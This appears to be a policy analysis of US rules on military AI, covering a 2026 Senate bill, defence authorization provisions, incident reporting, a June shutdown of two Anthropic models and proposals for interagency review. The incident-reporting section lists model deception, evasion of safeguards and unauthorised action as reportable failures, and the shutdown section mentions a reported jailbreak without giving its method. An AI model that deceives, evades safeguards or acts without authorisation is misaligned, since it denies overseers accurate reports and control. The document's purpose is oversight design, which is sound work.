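The law professor Alan Rozenshtein and the commentators Castro and Plummer argue that a department and a supplier should not set rules on force and surveillance by bargaining with each other. The Anthropic dispute supports their argument. Nobody in the talks represented the people a model might help to target or watch, and the draft clauses became public because of a lawsuit. The talks also covered only one company's product, so when they failed, the department had a deal with a rival within hours.

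A statute avoids most of these problems. It binds every supplier, so none loses business by complying, and a new chief executive or defense secretary cannot simply drop it. It also addresses Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives", since voters elect Congress. Legislators lack the developers' knowledge of where models fail, but they can get some of it by requiring companies to report failures, as several proposals would.

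### The Secure and Accountable Military AI Act

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026, three days before President Trump signed NSPM-11. The bill would set rules for specific technologies and for specific uses. It would apply only to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA but not the CIA.

The bill sorts out "high-consequence" uses of AI for special treatment. The defense secretary would have to designate at least these:

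- choosing targets for a nuclear weapon, or launching or detonating one
- supporting decisions about lethal strikes, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets
- supporting cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems
- autonomous weapons, including those that a person supervises
- certain kinds of analysis of people in the United States

The secretary could add other categories that carry a serious risk of death, unlawful force or major mission failure.

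The item on lethal strikes matters most for commercial AI. Claude's use in Maven was not subject to senior review under Directive 3000.09 because an officer approved each strike. S. 4656 would cover the software even with that approval, because helping to recommend the target is enough for the bill to apply.

Before the military used AI for one of these purposes in a real operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it met the bill's conditions. The official could not rank below an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This would keep the decision away from the unit that wants the tool, but Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of speeding up adoption, could provide the confirmation alone.

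Eight conditions apply "as appropriate to the application". The department must test the system realistically, against an adversary's interference where feasible, and complete a legal and policy review. It must write down the intended missions, the known limitations and the ways the system can fail. Operators need training and clear procedures for overriding the system or switching it off, and there must be a fallback in case it breaks. The department must also keep logs good enough for an investigation and continue monitoring the system after deployment.

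Much of this is ordinary good practice, but the logging condition would be a gain because it would legally require the records that an investigator of the Minab strike would need. The bill also requires an identified person to answer for each high-consequence use. That person must be able to pause the system and, as far as technically feasible, see the information behind its recommendations. The bill further requires a procedure for reporting doubts to superiors, which might have helped the analyst who flagged changes at the school in 2019.

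None of the conditions expressly requires anyone to check the age or accuracy of the data that a system uses in operation, even though the leaked findings on Minab partly blamed old imagery. A model that passed every test on good data could still repeat a ten-year-old mistake from a database.

The House and Senate Armed Services Committees would receive notice of a high-consequence use 15 days before its first deployment. The notice would describe the application, its mission, the test results, the safeguards and the people accountable for it. In "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security, the secretary could instead send the notice up to 48 hours after deployment, with an explanation. A war would presumably qualify, so if the military rushed a system into use on the first day of a campaign, the committees might learn of it only after thousands of strikes.

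The 15-day rule also applies only to the first deployment of a "category" of application. If the department defined its category as "AI support for targeting", one notice could cover Claude, its replacement and every later model. The bill does not address existing uses, so officials could argue that Maven needed no notice.

### Weapons and people the bill would put off limits

Directive 3000.09 lets the department build an autonomous weapon if it passes review. S. 4656 would reverse that default by barring the department from developing, buying, fielding or using one unless the weapon fits an exception.

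The exceptions mostly preserve existing defences. Supervised systems could shoot at incoming weapons to protect a base or a crewed ship, but they could not target people. Systems could also intercept surface-to-air missiles, or use non-lethal, non-kinetic means such as jamming against equipment. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets an operator has selected, would remain legal. Since the definition of "semi-autonomous" includes software that finds and ranks targets for the operator, the ban would not cover Maven. For any weapon that relied on an exception, the secretary would have to send Congress a certification covering legal review, testing and limits on where and when the weapon may operate, 30 days before fielding it.

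The department would have to ask Congress by name for any weapon outside the exceptions. The request would explain why a system with more human control could not do the job and include an opinion from the department's top lawyer on the laws of war. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution of approval. The bill speeds up the process by moving the resolution out of committee after 20 days, banning amendments and capping Senate debate at ten hours. An approval would expire after three years.

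Congress normally has to pass a law or refuse funding to stop a weapon the executive wants. Under this bill, either chamber could keep such a weapon out of service by doing nothing. This is the bill's boldest idea, and probably the main reason a department that has just announced an Autonomous Warfare Command would oppose the bill.

The bill treats nuclear weapons more simply. It bars the use of AI to select nuclear targets or to carry out a launch or detonation, with no approval route. (It also lists those uses among the ones a senior official may approve, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.)

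The rules on surveillance name activities instead of relying on a general phrase such as "mass surveillance". The department could not use AI to collect or analyse information about a "United States person" in the United States in order to:

- match the person's identity across datasets
- track the person's movements or habits
- map the person's contacts
- give the person a risk score
- build a watchlist entry or dossier
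- pick the person out for investigation

This rule is stricter in one respect than the limit Anthropic asked for, because it covers a file on a single individual. But "United States person" mainly means citizens and permanent residents, so the rule would not protect a foreign student in Ohio. It also would not protect an American on holiday in Paris. The bill exempts cyber defence, specific and credible threats to the military's people or property, and analysis to which the person has consented.

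Another clause would bar the department from using AI on data that agencies buy from brokers or find in leaks if its "primary purpose" is to get around legal protections for Americans. An agency would rarely admit to that purpose, and could say it bought location records because they were cheap and up to date.

The Commerce Secretary would have only a small advisory role. The defense secretary would decide which models count as "frontier" models, consulting the department's AI chief and the Commerce Secretary "as appropriate". That label would determine which companies must report incidents. Commerce would have no say in whether the military may use a model for targeting, although its standards institute is one of the few places in government that tests such models.

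### What Congress has already enacted

AI provisions usually become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defence policy. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, so members attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act on 18 December 2025, according to the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the act has a subtitle on AI.

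Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions. Many of them promote adoption. These are the ones that bear most on oversight:

| Section | What the Defense Department must do | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell the defence committees when it waives the review of an autonomous weapon, with the reasons and expected duration | Within 30 days of each waiver |
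| 1513 | Write security standards for AI systems and apply them to contractors | Progress update by 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Form a team to write a standard assessment for AI models | Team by 1 June 2026, framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | Form a committee of senior officials to plan for much more advanced AI | Committee by 1 April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |

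Another provision, Section 6602, requires each intelligence agency to track matters such as the safety, fairness and accountability of its AI, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law.

These provisions require the department to write standards, form groups and send notices, but none of them prohibits any use of AI. The act's ban on named technology covers certain foreign products, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek. Such a ban is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to look for the product. It is much harder to inspect for a forbidden use of a permitted product.

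Section 1533 comes closest to setting a test that a model could fail. Congress required performance standards but left the department to decide what they should be. Basumallik and colleagues accept that figures in a statute might become outdated quickly. They object instead to undefined phrases such as "governance structures" and "ultimate use case-based risk", which give the department little direction and Congress little to measure progress against.

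The act's deadlines are a bigger problem. The first required assessments are due two years after the act became law, but Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. The department could therefore adopt and retire several generations of a model before it had to assess any of them.

Section 1533 also requires assessments only for "major" systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department, and excludes systems that are still purely experimental. GenAI.mil and Maven easily meet that threshold, but a tool that 40 analysts use inside a special access programme does not, even if they use it to choose whom to kill. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The number of users is a poor guide to which software does the most harm, though it is a sensible guide to which would waste the most money if it worked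 badly.

The planning committee under Section 1535 has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. By 30 June, three months after the deadline for creating it, no public document showed whether it existed, and the act does not require the department to announce it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing. Without that kind of pressure, a committee like this could easily produce its report and do nothing else.

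The notice rule in Section 1061 is modest but better designed. Each notice must be unclassified, although the department may add a classified annex. The rule builds on the 2024 act, which gave the department 30 days to brief Congress on any change to Directive 3000.09, and the 2025 act, which required annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. If the department has finished the revision that NSPM-11 ordered, the defence committees should therefore hear about it, even if the public does not.

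The 2026 act leaves out the sort of product at the centre of this dispute. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* observes that the annual defence bill appears to rebuff companies that hoped to own a missile defence system and license its use to the Pentagon. But the bill does nothing about the spread of the same subscription model to surveillance and targeting tools such as Maven.

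### The bill for fiscal 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) on 4 June 2026, after heated debates about the Iran war, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Senate committee finished its version on 10 June. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both versions as efforts to check the Pentagon and says the Senate more strongly favors reporting requirements and restricting officials' travel until they meet those requirements.

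The Senate committee's text goes further on weapons than anything now in force. Arms Control Today reports that the text would write the existing review process into law and partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has never had a clear definition. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

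Most of this came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted into the committee's draft. That is decent evidence that rules on military AI can win votes from both parties, but winning them meant leaving out Gillibrand's strictest ideas. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft's nuclear ban covers the decision to launch or detonate a weapon but not the choice of targets. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic bills. In its summary, the committee also promotes a provision permitting a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

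The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee draft from May, takes a looser approach. It would give the department a year to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09. The new policies would have to cover software that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, and the draft specifically names target development. That would include Maven. But the department would write the requirements itself, guided by terms such as "appropriate", "combat-effective" and "operationally responsive", and operations under way could continue in the meantime.

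Putting Congress in charge could also speed up the adoption of AI. Another section of the same draft would make it a statutory objective to get AI systems onto the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release, the target in Hegseth's January memo. Existing testing requirements would still apply.

Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, while the Senate's bill was still the committee's version. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put robust limits in the final act.

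The bill had not become law by 8 December 2026, when the House committee released what it called the final text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Marcia Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the text ran to 4,110 pages, that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, and that the two chambers seemed to be handling the bill differently. The Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a stopgap to keep the government funded. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) noted that both chambers had released versions on 8 December.

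The December text's research title includes a pilot programme for tools that protect the data in AI systems, and requirements for the autonomy of unmanned surface vessels. These are much smaller matters than the Senate committee's weapons rules. Those rules and the House's incident programme can become law only if both chambers pass a text that includes them. Gillibrand's general ban on autonomous weapons and her ban on AI for nuclear targeting had already been dropped by June, when the Senate committee chose a different approach.

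### Reporting incidents

All three proposals would create a way to report failures of military AI, but they would catch different ones.

S. 4656 would use contracts to require companies that supply frontier models to report, within 72 hours of discovery, theft of a model's weights, spying by a foreign adversary, a compromised supply chain or tampering with training data. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities and worrying behaviour by a model, such as deception, evasion of safeguards or unauthorised action. The reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering. The defense secretary would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees, and would have to do the same for incidents that the department discovered itself.

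This would help with problems that show up in a developer's own laboratory, but less with failures in the field, because a company in Anthropic's position could not see them. An error like Minab might not count as an incident, because a model that passes on an outdated entry has not been stolen, poisoned or deceptive. It would count only if officials treated the error as risky "behavior" by the model, or if the secretary added it under a catch-all provision.

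The House draft defines an incident as any case in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, performs much worse than it should or comes close to causing significant harm. If AI contributed to the strike on the school, the strike would clearly count as unintended harm. Soldiers, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could report incidents through a protected channel. The department could not punish someone for an honest report "alone", though a vindictive manager could look for a second reason.

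The House programme is also designed to lead to changes. An official would standardise the reports, get access to logs and look for patterns, such as similar errors in two commands, which nobody is now in a position to notice. For the most serious incidents, the department would need a written plan and would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it continued using the system.

The draft's weakness is that Congress would get little detail about individual incidents. It requires "prompt" reports within the department without defining the word, and the committees would receive only an annual report from 2027 to 2031. That unclassified report would give totals, trends and remedies, so a committee might learn that there had been 60 incidents in a year without learning that one of them killed 150 people.

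The Senate committee's repository would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are the most valuable because they are common enough to study and involve no deaths. The best arrangement would probably combine the House's definition and protected channel with the seven-day notice in S. 4656.

### Loopholes and who interprets them

Critics of legislation can point out that lawyers will draft around any definition, and the bills contain gaps that would help them. Under S. 4656, a contractor has to report incidents only if the defense secretary has labelled its model "frontier". The bill sets no deadline for that decision, so if the secretary never labelled a model, no contractor would have to report. The surveillance section makes an exception for activity that federal law expressly authorises, but the sentence structure leaves unclear whether the exception covers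 everything on the list or only picking people out for investigation. One clause on protected speech is missing words and makes no sense as written.

Drafters can fix slips like these before a bill passes. A harder problem is that every rule has limits, and officials will find reasons to claim that what they are doing falls just outside them. Use-specific definitions help because they are harder to evade by changing products. A rule on software that recommends targets for lethal strikes would still apply if a company renamed its model or made it smaller. Congress can also correct its mistakes in the annual bill, as it has done with three successive acts on Directive 3000.09. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that it next require a fresh notice when a waiver outlasts its expected duration.

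A harder objection is that the executive would interpret its own limits. Under S. 4656, the defense secretary designates the uses, picks the approving official, certifies the weapons and decides what counts as extraordinary. Nobody outside the department has to agree, except when Congress votes on a new weapon, and the bill sets no penalty for wrong decisions. A secretary who believes speed matters more than "imperfect alignment" would apply the bill's terms differently from one who does not.

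The Anthropic litigation suggests that precise statutory language constrains officials when a case gets to court. Judge Lin ruled against Hegseth partly because he had skipped steps that Congress had written into law, while the D.C. Circuit, applying a broader statute, found for the government.

But Anthropic knew what had happened to it and could afford to sue. A person named in a secret dossier, or a family in a foreign country after an air strike, is in a much worse position to do so, and S. 4656 gives neither a right to sue. For the uses that worry people most, the committees that receive the notices would be mainly responsible for enforcement.

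Those committees often cannot speak publicly about what they read. A notice about a targeting system would probably be classified, so members who thought the system reckless could not explain why to voters or to colleagues without access. Under S. 4656, the notices would also go only to the Armed Services Committees, even when AI was used to analyze Americans, which is traditionally a concern of the intelligence and judiciary committees too.

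A committee can still apply some pressure without revealing secrets. It can summon officials, delay funding or change the law. For example, the Senate panel threatened Hegseth's travel funds over the Minab report. Members can also say publicly that a document has not arrived. They did so repeatedly over Minab, and a legal deadline would have strengthened their complaint.

Hegseth's letters to Congress about the Anthropic designation showed that a notice can arrive on time and still contain little information. S. 4656 requires specifics, such as a summary of the tests, but it doesn't require any part of its 15-day notices to be unclassified. Section 1061 includes such a requirement. If S. 4656 used the same wording, an unclassified notice could at least name the category of use and the official who approved it, with the rest in a classified annex.

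## The view that several agencies should decide together

A fourth group wants departments with different interests to decide together whether to approve military AI. S. 4656 would instead leave the defense secretary in charge of approval, with the commerce secretary advising on one definition.

Supporters argue that a model like Claude is an export, an intelligence aid, a possible hacking tool and an office assistant, and that a decision about one role can affect the others. The Defense Department knows what commanders need, but it has little reason to ask how a restriction would affect sales abroad, or how a broker obtained the phone records an analyst is about to feed into a model. The Commerce Department follows the sales and tests the models but doesn't see the missions. Civilian and military AI are also hard to regulate separately. The Atlantic Council's *Second-Order Impacts of Civil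 Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* (2025) argues that the broadest civilian AI laws affect defence even though they exempt military use.

A standing procedure can also deal with uses that the drafters of a rule did not foresee. For instance, a committee empowered to review any worrying use could have examined Claude's role in Maven, even though Directive 3000.09 did not cover it.

Deciding together would also give a department and a supplier somewhere to take a disagreement. An article in DefenseScoop (2026) observed that ordinary government contracts are not designed to settle disputes over the basic rules. Agencies and companies therefore have to interpret the rules for themselves. In the Anthropic dispute, the two sides interpreted them differently and ended up in two courts.

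### The June shutdown

In June 2026 several parts of the government acted on commercial models without any settled procedure. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), by Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, describes what happened. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 12 June, after about 24 hours of activity, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees.

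Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. Commerce restored Mythos 5 to a set of trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June, according to a letter from five senators that Senator Schiff's office (2026) released. Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

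HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes how Commerce's export-control bureau increasingly uses "is informed" letters, which tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular product. The bureau had already sent such letters to NVIDIA about chips for China. It is less clear that export law covers a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server, since the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over this on 23 June.

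Agencies might have reached the same decision through a joint procedure, but somebody would have had to check Amazon's finding, and another agency might have asked whether a patch would be enough. The NSA had reportedly begun deploying Mythos that spring, so it had its own reasons to care about the answer. Rasser's strongest point is that companies can influence decisions even without a formal review body, which critics worry they would capture. In June, a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary set off the shutdown, and the government published no written findings.

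### Four published proposals

The published proposals for joint decisions mostly concern which models companies may release. They were written with biological weapons and hacking in mind more than military use of chatbots.

The earliest of the four is the Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023). It proposes that regulators concentrate on "high consequence" uses of AI and that a central office collect tools for review and send each to the regulator for its sector. The office could be a new agency, part of the White House, or part of an existing body such as the Commerce Department or the FTC.

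In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed licences for the most powerful AI models. Their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, held in the policy archive AGORA, lists four options for who should issue them. The first is an interagency body modelled on the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies. In December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan turned the proposal into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which lapsed when that Congress ended.

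In July 2026, Rasser proposed a new agency with its own legal powers. It would decide most cases itself and bring in other departments for the most serious ones.

| | Special Competitive Studies Project, June 2023 | Senators' framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 | Rasser, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Submission of an AI tool for "high consequence" status | Plans to train or release a model that used more than 10^26 computing operations | Notice that a developer intends to deploy such a model | Planned release of a frontier model, or a credible and acute threat |
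| **Who decides** | The sector's regulator, or the new authority itself | One of four: an interagency body, Commerce, the Energy Department or a new agency | A new under secretary of Commerce, coordinating with eight named agencies | The new agency |
| **Test** | How much the use could help or harm people and society | Sufficient safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks | Sufficient reduction of those risks and radiological ones | An independently validated security finding, with a remedy in proportion |
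| **Disputes between agencies** | No procedure | No procedure | No procedure, since the under secretary decides | "Interagency escalation" for acute threats, with no steps given |
| **Record** | Not specified | Reports to Congress on new risks | Reasons for any ban, sent to the developer, and yearly statistics for Congress | Written findings, including unclassified ones |
| **Appeal** | Not specified | Not specified | A second review, and an appeal to the Commerce Secretary | The courts |

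S. 5616 is the most detailed of these proposals. The Commerce office would design an evaluation with its partner agencies, and the developer would run it. The office would then compare the results with a "baseline" of what a person could do without the model to create a chemical, biological or other listed threat. If the remaining risk was too high, the under secretary could prohibit deployment, but would have to explain why.

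The eight partners include the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the export-control bureau, but not the FTC or the Trade Representative. Each would have to lend the office at least one employee for at least a year. None would have a vote or a veto, and the under secretary would coordinate with them on a particular review only "as appropriate". Commerce would therefore make the decision, with expert help. The senators had listed a joint body first in April, but by December they had put one official in charge.

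The 2024 framework does not say who would sit on its joint body. A policy brief from ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, mentions a similar committee, but only in a footnote, as an alternative to a bipartisan commission. The 2023 memo lists options with their advantages and drawbacks and does not recommend one design.

Rasser proposes deadlines and a useful range of remedies. A normal review would take 30 days. For an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then issue a temporary order, followed by a full written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might require only a patch and monitoring, while a more serious problem could require limiting who has access and keeping fuller logs. Rasser mentions "interagency escalation" but doesn't say which departments would take part or whose view would prevail if they disagreed.

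Other proposals would have agencies share information. In *After Mythos*, a May 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino suggest that the Director of National Intelligence run a central hub for information on AI risks. They also propose a council to bring in vetted outside experts during an emergency. The hub and council could help a decision-maker, but they would not decide whether an agency may use a model in a particular way.

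None of these texts proposes that the Defense Department, Commerce and the FTC decide together on a military use. A joint panel would extend them. The closest starting point is the 2023 memo's case-by-case review of uses, though the memo doesn't name the Defense Department or discuss military use.

### Adapting the idea to military uses

A panel that reviewed uses instead of models would need a different trigger. Both Senate texts set theirs at 10^26 operations, the kind of size threshold that Khlaaf and colleagues criticised. A panel on uses could begin a review when a system is given a new purpose or a new source of data. Moving Maven from ships to individual people would count, as would connecting it to a data broker's location records.

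Officials would need to know in advance which changes required approval. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy argues that a fair review of new models would let developers predict, before they finish training, whether a model will face review (De Mooy, 2026). She points out that the government has long published technical thresholds for encryption and computer hardware in its export rules while keeping its own assessment methods secret. The same approach could work for an intelligence unit, with the government publishing the categories of use that require approval and keeping individual cases secret.

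Deadlines are harder to transfer to military use. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release its model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This protects companies from government delays. If the Defense Department were the applicant, automatic approval would reward it for withholding information until time ran out, but automatic refusal would be dangerous in a war because one slow department could keep a useful defensive tool off the network. Perhaps the least bad option is short-term permission that requires complete logs and expires unless the panel renews it.

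De Mooy also wants a fixed list of possible outcomes, written reasons, an appeal to a different authority and annual public statistics. The written reasons and statistics would transfer fairly easily, but the appeal would not, because the person with the strongest complaint is often on the watch list and wouldn't know the panel had met. In practice, appeals would come from the department that wanted to use the AI or from a member agency that had opposed its use.

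The panel would also have to choose whether its members vote or only advise. If each member had a veto, the FTC could stop a programme whose purpose it only partly understood, but if members could only advise, the Defense Department could proceed despite their objections. S. 5616 doesn't help with this choice because the official who decides under that bill is not the official who wants to use the model.

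### What each regulator would bring

Suppose a military intelligence unit wants to use a commercial model to search purchased phone records for members of a foreign militia. The unit can explain why it needs the search and what happens to the names found. It also holds the logs and knows which other sources an analyst would check. A panel would also want information that the unit may not have.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could assess how reliable the model is. Rasser reports that it has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It has also tested foreign systems such as DeepSeek. Its experience is with models' general capabilities, including whether they could help with hacking or biology, so someone would still have to test how the model handles noisy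 location records inside Maven.

The centre has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser says it spends about a tenth as much as its British counterpart. Rosen and Covino recommend giving it at least $84 million a year and a basis in law, which it lacks. Without these, it could not both test every new military use and keep up with the companies' releases.

Commerce's export-control bureau would know who else could obtain the technology. If the unit planned to share its tool with an ally, the bureau could advise whether the model or the chips would need a licence. The bureau also has considerable power over companies, as Anthropic experienced in June. But an export licence controls who receives a product and does not govern how an American analyst uses it.

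The FTC would know the most about the records. In January 2024 it accused the location-data broker X-Mode of failing to tell people that their data would go to government contractors for national security purposes. In December 2024 it announced a settlement with Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel. Government agencies had bought the two companies' location data. The order prohibits the companies from selling or using records of visits to sensitive places such as clinics and churches, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement.

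Those exceptions limit what the FTC can do about military use under its existing orders. It can stop a broker from selling an advertiser a list of phones that visited a clinic, but a security agency could still buy similar records under the exceptions. A seat on a panel would let the FTC raise concerns before the purchase. It could explain whether and how the broker had obtained consent, and ask how many Americans were in a file that the unit described as foreign.

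The FTC could also act against suppliers. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024), a survey for the Institute for Law & AI, ranks export rules and the FTC's consumer-protection powers among the more promising existing tools, and antitrust law lower. If a company advertised a ban on domestic surveillance that its government contract didn't contain, the FTC could investigate the advertisement as deceptive. The case might be difficult to prove if the contract was classified.

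The FTC's political independence is open to question, though. The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under the previous administration, to check that none relied on legal theories that unduly burden AI. A commission under that pressure may be reluctant to challenge a programme the White House wants.

The US Trade Representative would have less to say about the militia case, but more about whether foreign customers would keep trusting American models. The senators wrote that the share price of a Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June shutdown. The rise may have had other causes, but a foreign bank or ministry that lost access to its model overnight would have good reason to look for another supplier.

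### What the government set up in 2026

Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order creates a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and for naming the most capable ones "covered frontier models".

Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, jointly lead the design of the process. They must consult Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the testing centre. Treasury's role makes sense because of its connection to the banks. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos.

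The director of the NSA makes the decision about a model. The director must consult CISA and two White House officials, along with others from the Defense Department as appropriate, but does not have to consult Commerce or Treasury, even though Treasury helps design the test. The order gives the other agencies no veto and no way to escalate a disagreement.

A participating developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, which the government helps choose. The order says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so it gives a company no appeal if the NSA misjudges whether its model is covered.

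Putting the NSA in charge makes technical sense, because few agencies know as much about hacking. But the NSA is also a customer, so it benefits from early access to a powerful model whatever the test results are. OpenAI and others in the industry argued for a civilian evaluator, according to Horizon. ControlAI's brief recommends against placing an evaluator in the Defense Department or an intelligence agency, because legal rules on information about Americans would complicate the evaluator's dealings with American companies.

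In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien welcome the order but report several complaints from their colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The order doesn't explain which factors will set the threshold, gives outside evaluators no apparent role, and covers hacking but not biology or AI that speeds up AI research. Their colleague Theo Bearman adds that outside testers have already struggled to reach firm conclusions because companies gave them too little time.

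The finished framework is secret too. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported in August that the White House had completed it on time but had not released it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reportedly seen a draft and sent joint comments, and the White House accepted their request to keep running certain tests during development without interference. The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered.

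Secrecy about the tests themselves is reasonable, since a detailed hacking benchmark would also help hackers, but secrecy about who decides and how is much harder to defend. On 9 September, 28 groups, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer advocates Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the framework's standards and structure. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they warn that a document only the largest companies have seen could entrench those companies. Days after the order, according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told Commerce's testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

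Five Democratic senators asked the most useful questions about joint decisions in a letter of 3 August. Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly asked which agencies and officials decide whether to restrict a model, and what role each plays. They also asked what notice a company would get, whether it could submit technical evidence and how it could appeal. They gave the administration 30 days to reply.

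The senators objected to "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and wanted Congress to pass a public framework. They also asked for criteria that would separate an isolated jailbreak from a dangerous capability, so they were not rejecting individual decisions. They sent the letter to State, Treasury, Commerce and three White House officials, but not to the Defense Department, even though its NSA director makes the central decision under the order.

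The government's AI export programme comes closer to a shared decision. Teams of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips to models, and the chosen packages may get priority in licensing and help from American officials. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* reports that leaders from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office make the final choices based on "national interest".

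Commerce does not plan to rank the proposals or use a fixed scoring formula. There is a presumption that at least 51 percent of the hardware content should be American, but Commerce can reject a proposal that meets that threshold or approve one that doesn't. That flexibility may suit an export package whose value depends on the country buying it, but it also makes it hard for a rejected company to show that officials made a mistake or treated a rival differently.

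The export programme gives the Defense Department a say in a trade decision, but trade regulators have no similar say in defence decisions. According to Horizon, NSPM-11 does not mention Commerce. Executive Order 14409 concerns how dangerous a model could be in the wrong hands, and the export programme concerns what to sell abroad. The NSA could correctly designate a model as covered and then use it to search Americans' records, and the search would not be reviewed under either process.

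In September 2025, GAO counted ten executive-branch groups with some role in overseeing or advising on AI. One of them, the Select Committee on AI, has one co-chair from the White House and another who rotates among the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. Its job is to advise on research priorities and coordinate federal efforts, so it would need a very different mandate to rule on the NSA's use of a model.

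### Responsibility, delay and access

Supporters of the chain of command can object that if five departments had approved AI support for targeting in Maven, each could have blamed the others after the strike on the school in Minab. A partial answer is that a panel would approve a category of use, while an officer would still approve each strike and answer for it. But an official who had relied on the panel's approval would still cite it to investigators.

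*A Pragmatic Roadmap*, the Asia Society's study of US-China talks on AI safety, describes a related problem that it calls an "expertise-authority gap." The people who know most about testing models often lack the power to regulate them, and regulators often lack that knowledge. The study lists nine American agencies or groups of agencies with something useful to contribute, but finds that no single institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. A new panel might close the gap, or it might only add a tenth body to the list. Putting one official in charge, as S. 5616 does, makes clear who is accountable but turns the other agencies into advisers.

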